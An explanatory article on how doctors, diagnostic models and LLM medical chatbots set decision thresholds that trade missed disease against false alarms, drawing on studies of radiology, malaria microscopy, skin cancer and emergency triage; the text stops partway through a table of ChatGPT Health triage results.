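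The rule a team uses to combine its readers' opinions also works as a threshold. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, three radiologists read scans for tuberculosis. The most experienced missed 9 of 55 cases and the least experienced missed 15, but the published percentages imply that the most experienced raised about 121 false alarms and the least experienced about 57. Flagging every patient whom any of the three suspected cut the misses to 5 and raised the false alarms to about 152. Requiring two of them to agree left at least 17 misses.

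### Testing the wrong patients

Doctors can order many tests and still not test the patients who most need them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found this in emergency testing for heart attacks. They used a machine-learning model to predict patients' risk, then compared doctors' testing decisions with patients' later outcomes. Doctors tested many people whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test, and left untested predictably high-risk patients, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die. Differences in testing rates between shifts supported the same conclusion.

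A lower threshold would have helped some of the untested patients, but it would also have led to more tests for people at low risk. Ranking the patients by risk more accurately could have reduced both errors.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2014), in *Negative Tests and the Efficiency of Medical Care*, studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism in a 20% sample of claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Doctors who ordered scans more often found clots in a smaller share of them, as expected if their thresholds were lower. The researchers estimated that 84% of doctors ordered scans even when the costs exceeded the expected benefits. That figure depends on the values they assumed for finding a clot and for the harms of testing.

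### When caution comes from a wrong estimate

Some doctors who seem cautious may think disease is more likely than it is. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training. The participants read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of disease before and after a test. The researchers compared these estimates with ranges drawn from published evidence.

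| Patient and test result | Chance of disease from the evidence | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman of 45 with a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% |
| Woman of 35 with signs of pneumonia but a negative chest X-ray | 10–19% | 50% |
| Woman of 43 with atypical chest pain and a positive exercise test | 2–11% | 70% |
| Man of 65 with no pain on urinating and a positive urine culture | 0–8.3% | 80% |

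Most of the error in practitioners' estimates was present before the test. They put the 45-year-old woman's risk of breast cancer at 5% before her mammogram, when it was 0.2% to 0.3%. They also overestimated the risk in a purely numerical question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. About 2% of people with a positive result would have the disease, but the median answer was 95%.

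Overestimating the chance of disease has the same effect as using a low threshold. A doctor who intends to act only when a patient's chance of breast cancer reaches 50% would, if she made the median error, act on a positive mammogram when the real chance was 3% to 9%, which could happen to be the right decision. After the negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics. The patient's real risk was 10% to 19%, close to the 13% threshold that Chan and colleagues inferred from radiologists' behaviour, so treating her may be reasonable even though the 50% estimate was far too high.

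Treating the man with the positive urine culture is harder to defend. He had bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of an infection that needed treatment, and 71% of the practitioners would have given him antibiotics. Overestimates can also lead doctors to miss disease. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that a diagnosis based on a false positive can stop doctors from finding the real cause of the symptoms.

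### Rare cancers are easier to miss

Cancer is rare in breast screening, with three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss more cancers. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular breast screening caseload. Fourteen radiologists read them without knowing which cases were part of the study, and about 1% of all the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancer.

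The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. But experiments that vary only the frequency of the target give similar results. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did.

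The criterion *c* was about −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists needed stronger visual evidence to act in the clinic. This does not necessarily mean they were less cautious there, because the same evidence implies a lower chance of cancer when cancer is rare. In this model, the weakest evidence on which a reader acts has a likelihood ratio of *e* raised to the power *d′* × *c*, or about 0.6 in the laboratory and 1.2 in the clinic. Multiplying each ratio by the odds of cancer in that setting, and converting the result to a probability, gives a threshold of about 38% in the laboratory and about 1% in the clinic.

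By this rough calculation, the radiologists acted on a much smaller chance of cancer in the clinic, even though they missed more cancers there. This would make sense if they cared more about missing cancer in a real patient. The calculation pools readers with different skills and uses only 100 mammograms, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

A lower threshold also can't help with a tumour that the radiologist never looks at. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) used eye-tracking to study why radiologists missed tumours that had spread to the liver. For 37 of 75 tumours, most misses occurred after the radiologist had looked at the tumour for less than two seconds. For the other 38, the radiologist had usually looked longer but not recognised it as cancer. The split depends on the two-second limit, but it suggests that radiologists would avoid many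 misses by searching more thoroughly rather than by lowering their threshold.

Making targets seem more common does not solve the problem either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a search task designed to resemble breast screening. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling images with targets from images without them. The paper concluded that this would be too many false alarms for a screening service.

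Radiologists can miss a rare disease even when it is very dangerous. In *Accuracy of Chest Computed Tomography in Distinguishing Cystic Pleuropulmonary Blastoma*, a study of 477 lung lesions in children, the radiologists' original reports identified only 33% of the malignant ones, with a specificity of 99%. Few lesions were malignant, so the true percentage identified could be anywhere from 12% to 62%. A lesion reported as benign may still be removed, but these radiologists were clearly not reporting cancer at the slightest suspicion.

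### What extra caution costs in breast screening

By Morgan and colleagues' figures, a woman like the one they describe has a 3% to 9% chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. For each cancer found, about 10 to 32 women have a false alarm. Women with false alarms face more imaging and worry, and some have a biopsy they did not need.

The results of Evans and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more false alarms extra caution might cause. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer. At the error rates from the clinic, radiologists would miss 12 cancers and raise about 1,990 false alarms. At the laboratory rates, they would miss about 5 and raise about 2,690. They would find 7 more cancers but raise 700 more false alarms, or nearly 100 for each extra cancer, so the change would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. These numbers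 illustrate the trade-off but don't predict the results of a real service, because the test mammograms were not typical and the 20% false alarm rate is far above the 2% among the Swedish radiologists who originally read their images in routine screening.

Finding a cancer does not always help the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and diagnosing one is called overdiagnosis. A woman who is overdiagnosed may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that do her no good. Accuracy studies still count her as a true positive, so overdiagnosis makes a low threshold look better than it is.

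The threshold formula can account for overdiagnosis. Suppose finding a harmful cancer does as much good as 19 false alarms do harm, which gives a threshold of 5%. Now suppose a quarter of the cancers found are harmless, and treating one does as much harm as 8 false alarms. The average benefit of finding a cancer falls to 0.75 × 19 − 0.25 × 8 = 12.25 false alarms, and the threshold rises to about 7.5%. These figures are invented, but in general, the more overdiagnosis there is, the higher the threshold should be.

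False alarms can also delay the diagnosis of other patients. If a clinic can assess 50 women a week and radiologists start sending it 60, the queue grows by 10 women every week. After ten weeks, a newly referred woman waits two weeks longer, whether or not she has cancer. A doctor who refers one more doubtful case is unlikely to see this delay, because it affects someone else's patient.

### Clinicians and AI at the same specificity

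Comparing sensitivity alone can make a difference in threshold look like a difference in skill, because a lower threshold raises sensitivity. In the Swedish mammography study, the AI had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 61% and 98% for the radiologists in routine screening. *d′* was about 2.2 for the AI and 2.3 for the radiologists, so they were about equally good at telling women with cancer from those without it. Raising the AI's threshold until its specificity was also 98% would have lowered its sensitivity to roughly 58%, assuming that the scores follow normal curves.

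Esteva and colleagues' skin cancer model had higher sensitivity than most dermatologists at the same specificity, but the dermatologists saw only photographs. In a clinic, they could have asked whether a mole had changed, felt it and looked at the rest of the patient's skin.

### What stored images leave out

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read cases with or without contextual information of this kind, and with or without an AI's predictions. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

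Emergency doctors also interpret tests using what they know about the patient. In interviews for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician described a patient with all the risk factors for pneumonia caused by inhaling food or fluid, and would probably have treated her even if her X-ray had been clear. In a study based only on images, that decision would look like ignoring the evidence. GPs sometimes have a gut feeling that a patient is ill, and the higher rate of cancer among patients who prompted one suggests that these feelings can be informative too.

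Studies of stored images and written cases therefore probably underestimate clinicians, but extra information does not guarantee a better decision. The doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study had met their patients and still left people at high risk untested. The radiologists in the veterans' hospitals also made decisions about real patients, yet varied widely in skill.

Studies of AI in everyday use avoid some of these problems but have others. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism while a US health system introduced an AI tool. Once the tool was in use, radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. This difference does not necessarily mean that they took the risk of a missed clot too lightly, because an AI's positive results are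 usually wrong more often than its negative ones when a disease is uncommon. The study quotes an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for such tools. At an assumed prevalence of 10%, about 59% of positive results and fewer than 2% of negative ones would then be wrong.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have begun to defer to it too readily. Even after several years, some rejected half of its positive results while others accepted nearly all. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet separated radiologists' skill from their decision thresholds in these data, so a radiologist who often overrules the AI could be an expert correcting its mistakes, a poor reader rejecting correct results, or someone who needs more evidence before diagnosing a clot.

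## Can a diagnostic model be made to weigh the harm of its errors?

Developers usually train a diagnostic model to match the correct labels as closely as possible, without accounting for which errors hurt patients most. They can account for harm after training by moving the threshold or by using a table of harms to choose the least harmful action. They can also account for it during training, or have the system pass some cases to a clinician. In most direct comparisons so far, changing only the decision rule has worked at least as well as retraining the model.

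### Moving the threshold

In *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to recognise red blood cells that contain malaria parasites. They tested each network at the usual threshold of 0.5 and at a second threshold, which they chose on separate images to maximise the F2 score. This score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with more weight on sensitivity. For the deeper network, the second threshold was 0.05.

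| Deeper network, 4,134 test cells | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected cells missed | 177 | 61 |
| False alarms | 34 | 173 |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 97.1% |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 91.6% |

Lowering the threshold prevented 116 misses and added 139 false alarms, with no retraining. It also changed which network missed fewer infected cells. At 0.5 the smaller network missed fewer (144), but when each network had its own threshold, the deeper one missed 61 and the smaller one 86.

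Like the Youden index, the F2 score implicitly weighs the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm. For a network this accurate, maximising F2 treats a miss as about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio comes from the formula and isn't based on anything about malaria.

Half the test cells were infected, which makes the lower threshold's false alarms look few compared with the extra infected cells it found. If one cell in 100 were infected, the lower threshold would add about 119 false alarms for each extra infected cell it found. At the same error rate, about 84 of every 1,000 cells examined from a healthy person would be flagged, so a laboratory would also need to set how many flagged cells justify a diagnosis. The scores were also uncalibrated, and 0.05 was the lowest threshold the researchers tried, so an even lower one might have had a higher F2 score.

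### Choosing from a cost table

One threshold is not enough when there are several possible diagnoses and several things a doctor could do. The general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm. An action's expected harm is the harm it would do under each diagnosis, multiplied by the probability of that diagnosis and added up across all the diagnoses.

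In an invented example, a dermatologist who sees a mark on a patient's skin can reassure her, photograph the mark and check it again in three months, or take a biopsy. A model gives a 70% probability that the mark is a mole, 22% that it is a basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and 8% that it is a melanoma. The harms below are in units of one unnecessary biopsy.

| | Mole (70%) | Basal cell carcinoma (22%) | Melanoma (8%) | Expected harm |
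| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassure | 0 | 4 | 40 | 4.08 |
| Check in three months | 0.3 | 1 | 12 | 1.39 |
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The mark on the patient's skin is probably a mole, so a system that acted on the most likely diagnosis would reassure her. But a biopsy has about a sixth of the expected harm of reassuring her.

A single threshold for "cancer" can't reproduce these decisions. Two patients might each have a 90% chance of a mole and a 10% chance of cancer. If the possible cancer is melanoma, biopsy is the best action, with an expected harm of 0.90 compared with 1.47 for checking later. If it is basal cell carcinoma, checking later is best, with an expected harm of 0.37.

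The method needs accurate probabilities for every diagnosis, including rare ones, where there are few patients to check the probabilities against. Suppose the model gives a third patient a 95% chance of a mole, 2% of basal cell carcinoma and 3% of melanoma. Checking in three months has an expected harm of 0.67, compared with 0.95 for a biopsy, so the clinic would wait. But if 6% of such patients really had melanoma and 92% a mole, the expected harm would be 1.02 for checking later and 0.92 for a biopsy, and the clinic would be making the wrong choice for all of them.

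The table of scores can also be wrong. *On Calibrated Model Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2022) uses one to classify chest images as normal, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or COVID-19, and one of its aims is to avoid missing COVID-19. A correct answer earns 2.1 points, but mistaking COVID-19 for a normal chest earns 1.2, the same as mistaking a normal chest for COVID-19. When those are the only two possibilities, the threshold for reporting COVID-19 is therefore 50%.

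Another mistake is to measure costs from different baselines, as Elkan found in a widely used cost table for bank loans. The table assigned a cost of 0 to refusing an applicant who would have defaulted and a cost of 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, although the bank ends up with the same money in both cases.

### Putting the costs into training

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. With the usual logistic loss, a patient with the disease adds −log *p* to the total, where *p* is the predicted probability of disease, and a patient without it adds −log(1 − *p*). Developers who want fewer misses can multiply the first term by a weight *w*. For patients whose true risk is *q*, the prediction with the lowest average loss is then no longer *q* but

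*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

The weight multiplies the odds of disease by *w*. If *w* is 9, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 50%. A system that keeps the default threshold of 50% will therefore flag the same patients that a 10% threshold would have flagged using the original probabilities.

Changing the mix of patients in the training data has the same effect in theory. Elkan proved that developers can make a 50% threshold act like a threshold of *t* by multiplying the number of patients without the disease by *t* / (1 − *t*). For a 10% threshold, they would keep one in nine of these patients.

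Either way, the score is no longer a probability. A clinic that didn't know about the weight of 9 and applied a 10% threshold to the new scores would count the harm of a miss twice, flagging everyone with a true risk above 1.2%. Dividing the odds by *w* reverses the distortion if the model has fitted the weighted data well. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) developed a method for recovering the true probabilities from a weighted model and tested it on X-rays for pneumonia.

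Researchers often rebalance training data simply because a disease is rare. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of whom had cancer. Without rebalancing, a standard model caught only 31% of the cancers at a threshold of 50%, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing raised sensitivity to around 70%, but lowering the original model's threshold to 19% did the same, with similar specificity. Rebalancing hardly changed the AUC. The rebalanced models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of about four, and at thresholds of 30% or more, using them was worse than treating nobody.

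Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found much the same in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. In one of them, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. Discarding people without diabetes until the two groups were equal in size left the AUC at 0.83 but made the predicted odds roughly 30 times too high, enough to give a person of average risk a prediction above 50%. The one exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where discarding data improved one model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but made its probabilities much worse.

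Researchers disagree about whether this damage can be repaired. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, summarised by Andersen and colleagues, standard recalibration did not always fix it. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets and found that one recalibration step was enough. Discarding common cases did the most damage, raising the average gap between predicted and observed risk from under 1 percentage point to almost 40 on the most unbalanced dataset. SMOTE, which invents extra patients by blending the records of real ones, did less. But correcting the odds by formula did not work after SMOTE, because the invented patients change what the disease looks like in the data as well as how common it is. Many researchers would not notice these problems, since *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none of the 71 empirical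 studies it examined reported a measure of calibration.

It is still reasonable to argue that giving more weight to the patients who matter most might help a model learn to recognise them, which no later change to the threshold could do. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this idea on chest X-rays. They trained one version of a model with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, and another without weights whose predictions they adjusted afterwards with the formula above. They then judged both by the weighted loss, which the first version was trained to minimise. The weighted version did worse in all five runs, with an average loss of 0.805 compared with 0.749 for the other.

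Autor and colleagues' explanation is that heavy weights push the scores close together. With a weight of 99, true risks of 20% and 60% become scores of 96% and 99%, so learning to tell those patients apart barely reduces the loss. The same weight spreads very low risks apart, turning 0.1% and 1% into 9% and 50%. Weighting could therefore help when the model has already learned the easy distinctions and the hard ones that remain are near a low threshold. It might also help when a model is too simple to fit every patient's risk, because the weights then influence where it fits well. Dominitz and Manski's simulation of such a model gives this second possibility some support.

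The two versions differed less when compared by their decisions rather than their losses. Adjusting after training was about 6% better for pneumonia and 2% better for a collapsed lung, and made no difference on average for an enlarged heart or for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. These results come from one type of X-ray model with extreme weights, but they agree with Elkan's 2001 advice to train on the data as they are and account for the harm of errors afterwards. A developer who cares most about accuracy near the threshold can also recalibrate the model without retraining it, giving extra weight to patients whose risk is near the threshold, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proposes.

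### Learning from dermatologists' rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) used this method in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* to teach a model which errors dermatologists consider worst. They began with an ordinary model trained on 10,015 images to recognize seven skin diagnoses. Three dermatologists agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis. A second model took the first one's probabilities and image features and learned to predict the reward for each possible answer.

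On 1,511 new images, sensitivity for melanoma rose from 61.4% to 79.5%, mostly because the reward-trained model recognised melanomas that the ordinary model had misclassified as moles. Overall accuracy did not fall. Barata and colleagues then asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images and choose what to do, first alone and then with help from one of the models. They chose the best management in 57.4% of cases alone, 61.7% with the ordinary model and 65.3% with the reward-trained model, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from having any AI help. The rewards mattered more for melanoma, where the corresponding figures were 70.1%, 73.4% and 86.4%.

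The ordinary model is a weak baseline, because its output was just the most likely diagnosis. Barata and colleagues also applied thresholds suggested by ten experts to its probabilities.

| | Most likely diagnosis | Experts' thresholds | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant lesions removed, when the choice is to remove or dismiss | 78.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Malignant lesions managed wrongly, when local treatment is also possible | 21.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
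| Early melanomas removed, among 55 in high-risk patients | 5 | 14 | 34 |

Thresholds did as well as reinforcement learning in the first comparison and clearly better in the second, where they mismanaged about 16 malignant lesions instead of 41. This is not surprising, because when the decision about one image has no effect on the next, the expected reward of an action is the sum of its rewards for each diagnosis, weighted by the probability of that diagnosis. This can be calculated directly from the reward table and the probabilities, while reinforcement learning has to estimate it from examples.

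Reinforcement learning did much better in the third comparison, which involved 7,375 lesions on 524 people, most of whom had many moles. The model trained this way marked 34 of the melanomas for removal and another 11 for monitoring. When the threshold was lowered to the most cautious expert's figure instead, only 27 melanomas were marked for removal, and 98 patients had more than three benign lesions marked for removal, compared with 23 patients under reinforcement learning.

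The reinforcement learning model had two advantages over the threshold model that were unrelated to rewards. It compared each lesion with the average of the same patient's other lesions, as a dermatologist looks for the mole that doesn't match the rest, and the researchers had trained it on patients from this group. The threshold model judged each lesion separately and had learned from a different set of images. A fair test would give both models the same information. The reinforcement learning model also recommended monitoring 3,045 benign lesions, 42% of the total, which would require many photographs and return visits.

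Changing the rewards means retraining the model, whereas anyone can change a threshold quickly. The rewards also came only from doctors. Barata and colleagues hoped that patients and doctors would write the reward tables together, but later work has made little progress on this. *A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis* describes a reinforcement learning model that gets +1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for any wrong one, so missing a melanoma carries the same penalty as misdiagnosing a mole.

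Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, come closer. Their method makes one prediction from a community's view of a case and another from a physician's, and learns how much weight to give each. They have tested it only in simulations, where it gave more weight to physicians when the community's feedback was noisier. That makes sense if both groups are estimating the same fact, but if they want different things, it gives less influence to patients whose wishes are harder to measure.

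### Passing cases to a clinician

A system can also defer a case instead of deciding it. Many systems do this when the model's predicted probability is near 50%, meaning that disease is about as likely as not. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, mistakes do the most harm in other cases.

Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging a patient is a 5% risk of disease. The system should flag a patient with a 50% risk, which has an expected harm of 0.5 false alarms. For a patient with a 5% risk, flagging and reassuring both have an expected harm of 0.95 false alarms. The second patient has more to gain from a clinician's attention, although her predicted chance of being healthy is 95%. If a review is as bad as 0.3 false alarms, including the clinician's own mistakes, the system should defer to a clinician for every patient with a risk between about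 1.6% and 70%.

*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) compared the two approaches for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The model read signals from wearable sensors. One rule rejected the readings with predicted probabilities closest to 50%, and the other rejected those with the highest expected cost. A false alarm cost $690 for another test and a doctor's visit. A missed case cost between $1,123 and $2,471, depending on the assumed risk of a stroke within a year.

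Averaged over different rejection rates, the cost-aware rule reduced costs by 3.5% when a miss counted 1.6 times as much as a false alarm, by 8.1% at 2.4 times and by 13.2% at 3.6 times. After Bench added moderate noise to the signals, the rule increased costs by 0.5% at the lowest ratio and reduced them by 3.8% and 12.9% at the other two. Part of the benefit came from the threshold, which suited the costs in the cost-aware rule but was 50% in the other rule. The differences were smaller when both rules used the same threshold.

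Nobody reviewed the rejected readings. Bench left them out of the total, on the assumption that the wearer could take another reading with almost no trouble. The study therefore shows that expected cost can be better than confidence for choosing which readings to set aside, but it doesn't show what happens when a clinician has to deal with them.

The cost of treating a stroke is a poor measure of the harm it does to a patient. Bench set the cost of a correctly detected case at zero to isolate the cost of errors, but the study's own figures for tests, visits, blood thinners and treatment of bleeding add up to about $4,116 a year for such a case, more than the cost of a miss. With that figure in the table, the cheapest policy would be to flag nobody. Bench warns that a cost estimate can look more objective than it is if people don't see the assumptions behind it.

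Deferral saves work only if the system keeps a good share of the cases. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, raising a model's F1 score (which balances sensitivity and positive predictive value) from 0.70 to 0.82 on the patients it kept meant sending about half of all patients to a human. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a much larger saving, from a system for staging liver scarring that cut the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%. Like CoDoC, an earlier system that uses a model's confidence scores to combine AI and radiologists, this system relies on the model and the radiologists having different strengths. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, and the model was better at early scarring. If a clinician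 is no better than the model on the difficult cases, deferring them adds cost and delay without preventing misses.

The benefit of deferring cases to a clinician also depends on whether she judges them independently. Suppose 20 of the deferred patients have a disease, and a clinician reading alone would find 16 of them while the model would find 10. If she follows the model's suggestion in a random half of the cases, she will find about 13. The liver study notes that showing radiologists an AI's result can bias them, which may be one reason the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues overruled their AI less often over time.

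Trusting the AI too much is especially dangerous when it reports that nothing is wrong. In interviews for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, clinicians described finding coronary artery disease on heart scans that the software had reported as normal or low risk. One of the patients later had bypass surgery. These few remembered cases don't show how often this happens. The clinicians caught the errors because they still looked at scans that the software had cleared. A system that refers only uncertain cases to clinicians would not have shown them a scan it had misread with high confidence.

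### The patient's wishes and the next appointment

A table of harms describes patients in general, but the right action for one patient can depend on facts the table leaves out. In the skin example, checking the mark again in three months was the best choice for the patient with a 3% chance of melanoma. Its expected harm was 0.67, compared with 0.95 for a biopsy and 1.28 for reassurance. The 0.67 applies only if she comes back. If she doesn't, the plan is no better than reassurance, so a biopsy becomes the better choice once the chance that she won't return is above about 46%. She may be unlikely to return because she lives far from the clinic or is about to lose her insurance, and neither fact appears in a photograph of her skin.

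The patient may also weigh the harms differently. If three months of worry about a harmless mole would be 0.7 times as bad for her as an unnecessary biopsy, rather than 0.3 times, the expected harm of waiting rises to 1.05 and she should have the biopsy now. Another patient with the same mark might dread a scar on her face and prefer to wait. The model would give both patients the same probabilities, so the dermatologist has to ask each of them how bad she considers each harm.

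## Do medical chatbots act on the cost of a missed emergency?

A medical chatbot has a decision threshold even if nobody has set one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which usually answer in words rather than with a score. But if a chatbot tells one person with chest pain to go to the emergency department and another to see a doctor next week, its advice implies a level of risk at which emergency care becomes worthwhile. By the threshold formula, that level implies how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip. Several recent models can act on such a ratio if the prompt states it, but without it their thresholds vary widely. Badly placed thresholds explain only some of the emergencies that chatbots miss.

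### Finding the threshold

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, infer a model's threshold from its answers to two questions about each patient. They ask the model for the probability that the patient needs emergency care and, in a separate conversation so that neither answer can directly influence the other, whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.

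In an invented example, a chatbot gives these answers for eight patients:

| Probability of needing emergency care | 2% | 6% | 12% | 18% | 24% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the emergency department? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No threshold reproduces all eight decisions. Thresholds of 10% and 40% each get two wrong, while 25% gets only the patient at 12% wrong. At a threshold of 25%, the odds against an emergency are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so the chatbot acts as if missing an emergency were three times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Any threshold from just above 24% up to 30% fits equally well, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 3.2. With many more patients, Yamin and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the decisions. The threshold is the probability of an emergency at which the curve gives a 50% chance of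 a "yes".

This method doesn't require knowing which patients had real emergencies, because it compares the advice only with the model's own probabilities. The recovered ratio can therefore differ from the trade-off that patients face. Suppose the invented chatbot gives some patients a 25% probability of needing emergency care, but only 10% of them need it. The chatbot is then really acting at a risk of 10%, which corresponds to a ratio of 9. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were poorly calibrated. The models were still fairly consistent, since a single threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

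### Stating the costs in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues tested six models, each at three settings for how much reasoning it generates before answering. They used 1,248 versions of 78 short patient descriptions, or vignettes, from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). One describes a 58-year-old ex-smoker who passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. Some prompts did not say how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary referral. Others gave one of seven ratios, from 100 times as bad to one-hundredth as bad. A model that followed these instructions exactly would move its threshold from about 1% to about 99%.

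When they were not given the relative harm of each error, the models treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary referral. How much worse varied widely between models, and also changed with the reasoning setting of the same model. A hospital that switched models, or turned reasoning off to save money, could change its threshold without knowing it.

When the prompt stated the costs, GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning, and the DeepSeek models did so across most of the range when reasoning was on. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the costs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every setting but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a cost ratio produced similar results.

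*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with four older models that anyone can download, two from Qwen 2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. Each model classed 768 women as having a high or low risk of developing diabetes. Without stated costs, all four leaned towards "high", flagging 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who did not.

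The researchers then stated how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, using three different wordings. Making a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of twice as bad, should lower the threshold from 33% to about 5% and make "high" more likely. When a false alarm is the worse error, the same change from twice to 20 times as bad should raise the threshold from 67% to about 95% and make "high" less likely. Answers shifted in the right direction in both cases for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording, which were the two larger models with the original wording. In the larger Llama model, the odds of answering "high" about doubled in the first case and fell by about a fifth in the second.

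In many of the other combinations, a larger number had much the same effect whichever error it described. With one alternative wording, the larger Qwen model became less likely to answer "high" as a miss became more serious.

Liu, Ding and colleagues also examined the numbers that the models compute internally while processing a prompt. They could recover each woman's risk from these numbers about as accurately as conventional prediction models do (an AUC of about 0.83), and could also recover which error the prompt had described as worse. The internal numbers therefore contained both pieces of information, but the models mostly failed to combine them correctly. The study used one dataset and had the models answer without reasoning first. Yamin and colleagues' weakest results also came from models without reasoning, so the two studies are compatible.

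Prompts can also shift a threshold without stating how harmful each kind of error would be. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice to patients that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found that prompting made some models miss fewer patients who needed professional care but recommend more unnecessary care, which is consistent with a lower threshold. Other models continued to miss more of the patients who needed care. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 are among the newest models in such tests, but developers have since released others.

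### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it that month with 60 vignettes, made by writing 30 cases once with test results or other measurements and once without. They presented each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the advice, such as someone playing down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Physicians had agreed on the right level of urgency for each vignette. The table shows the results for the half of the vignettes where they accepted only one answer.

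| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
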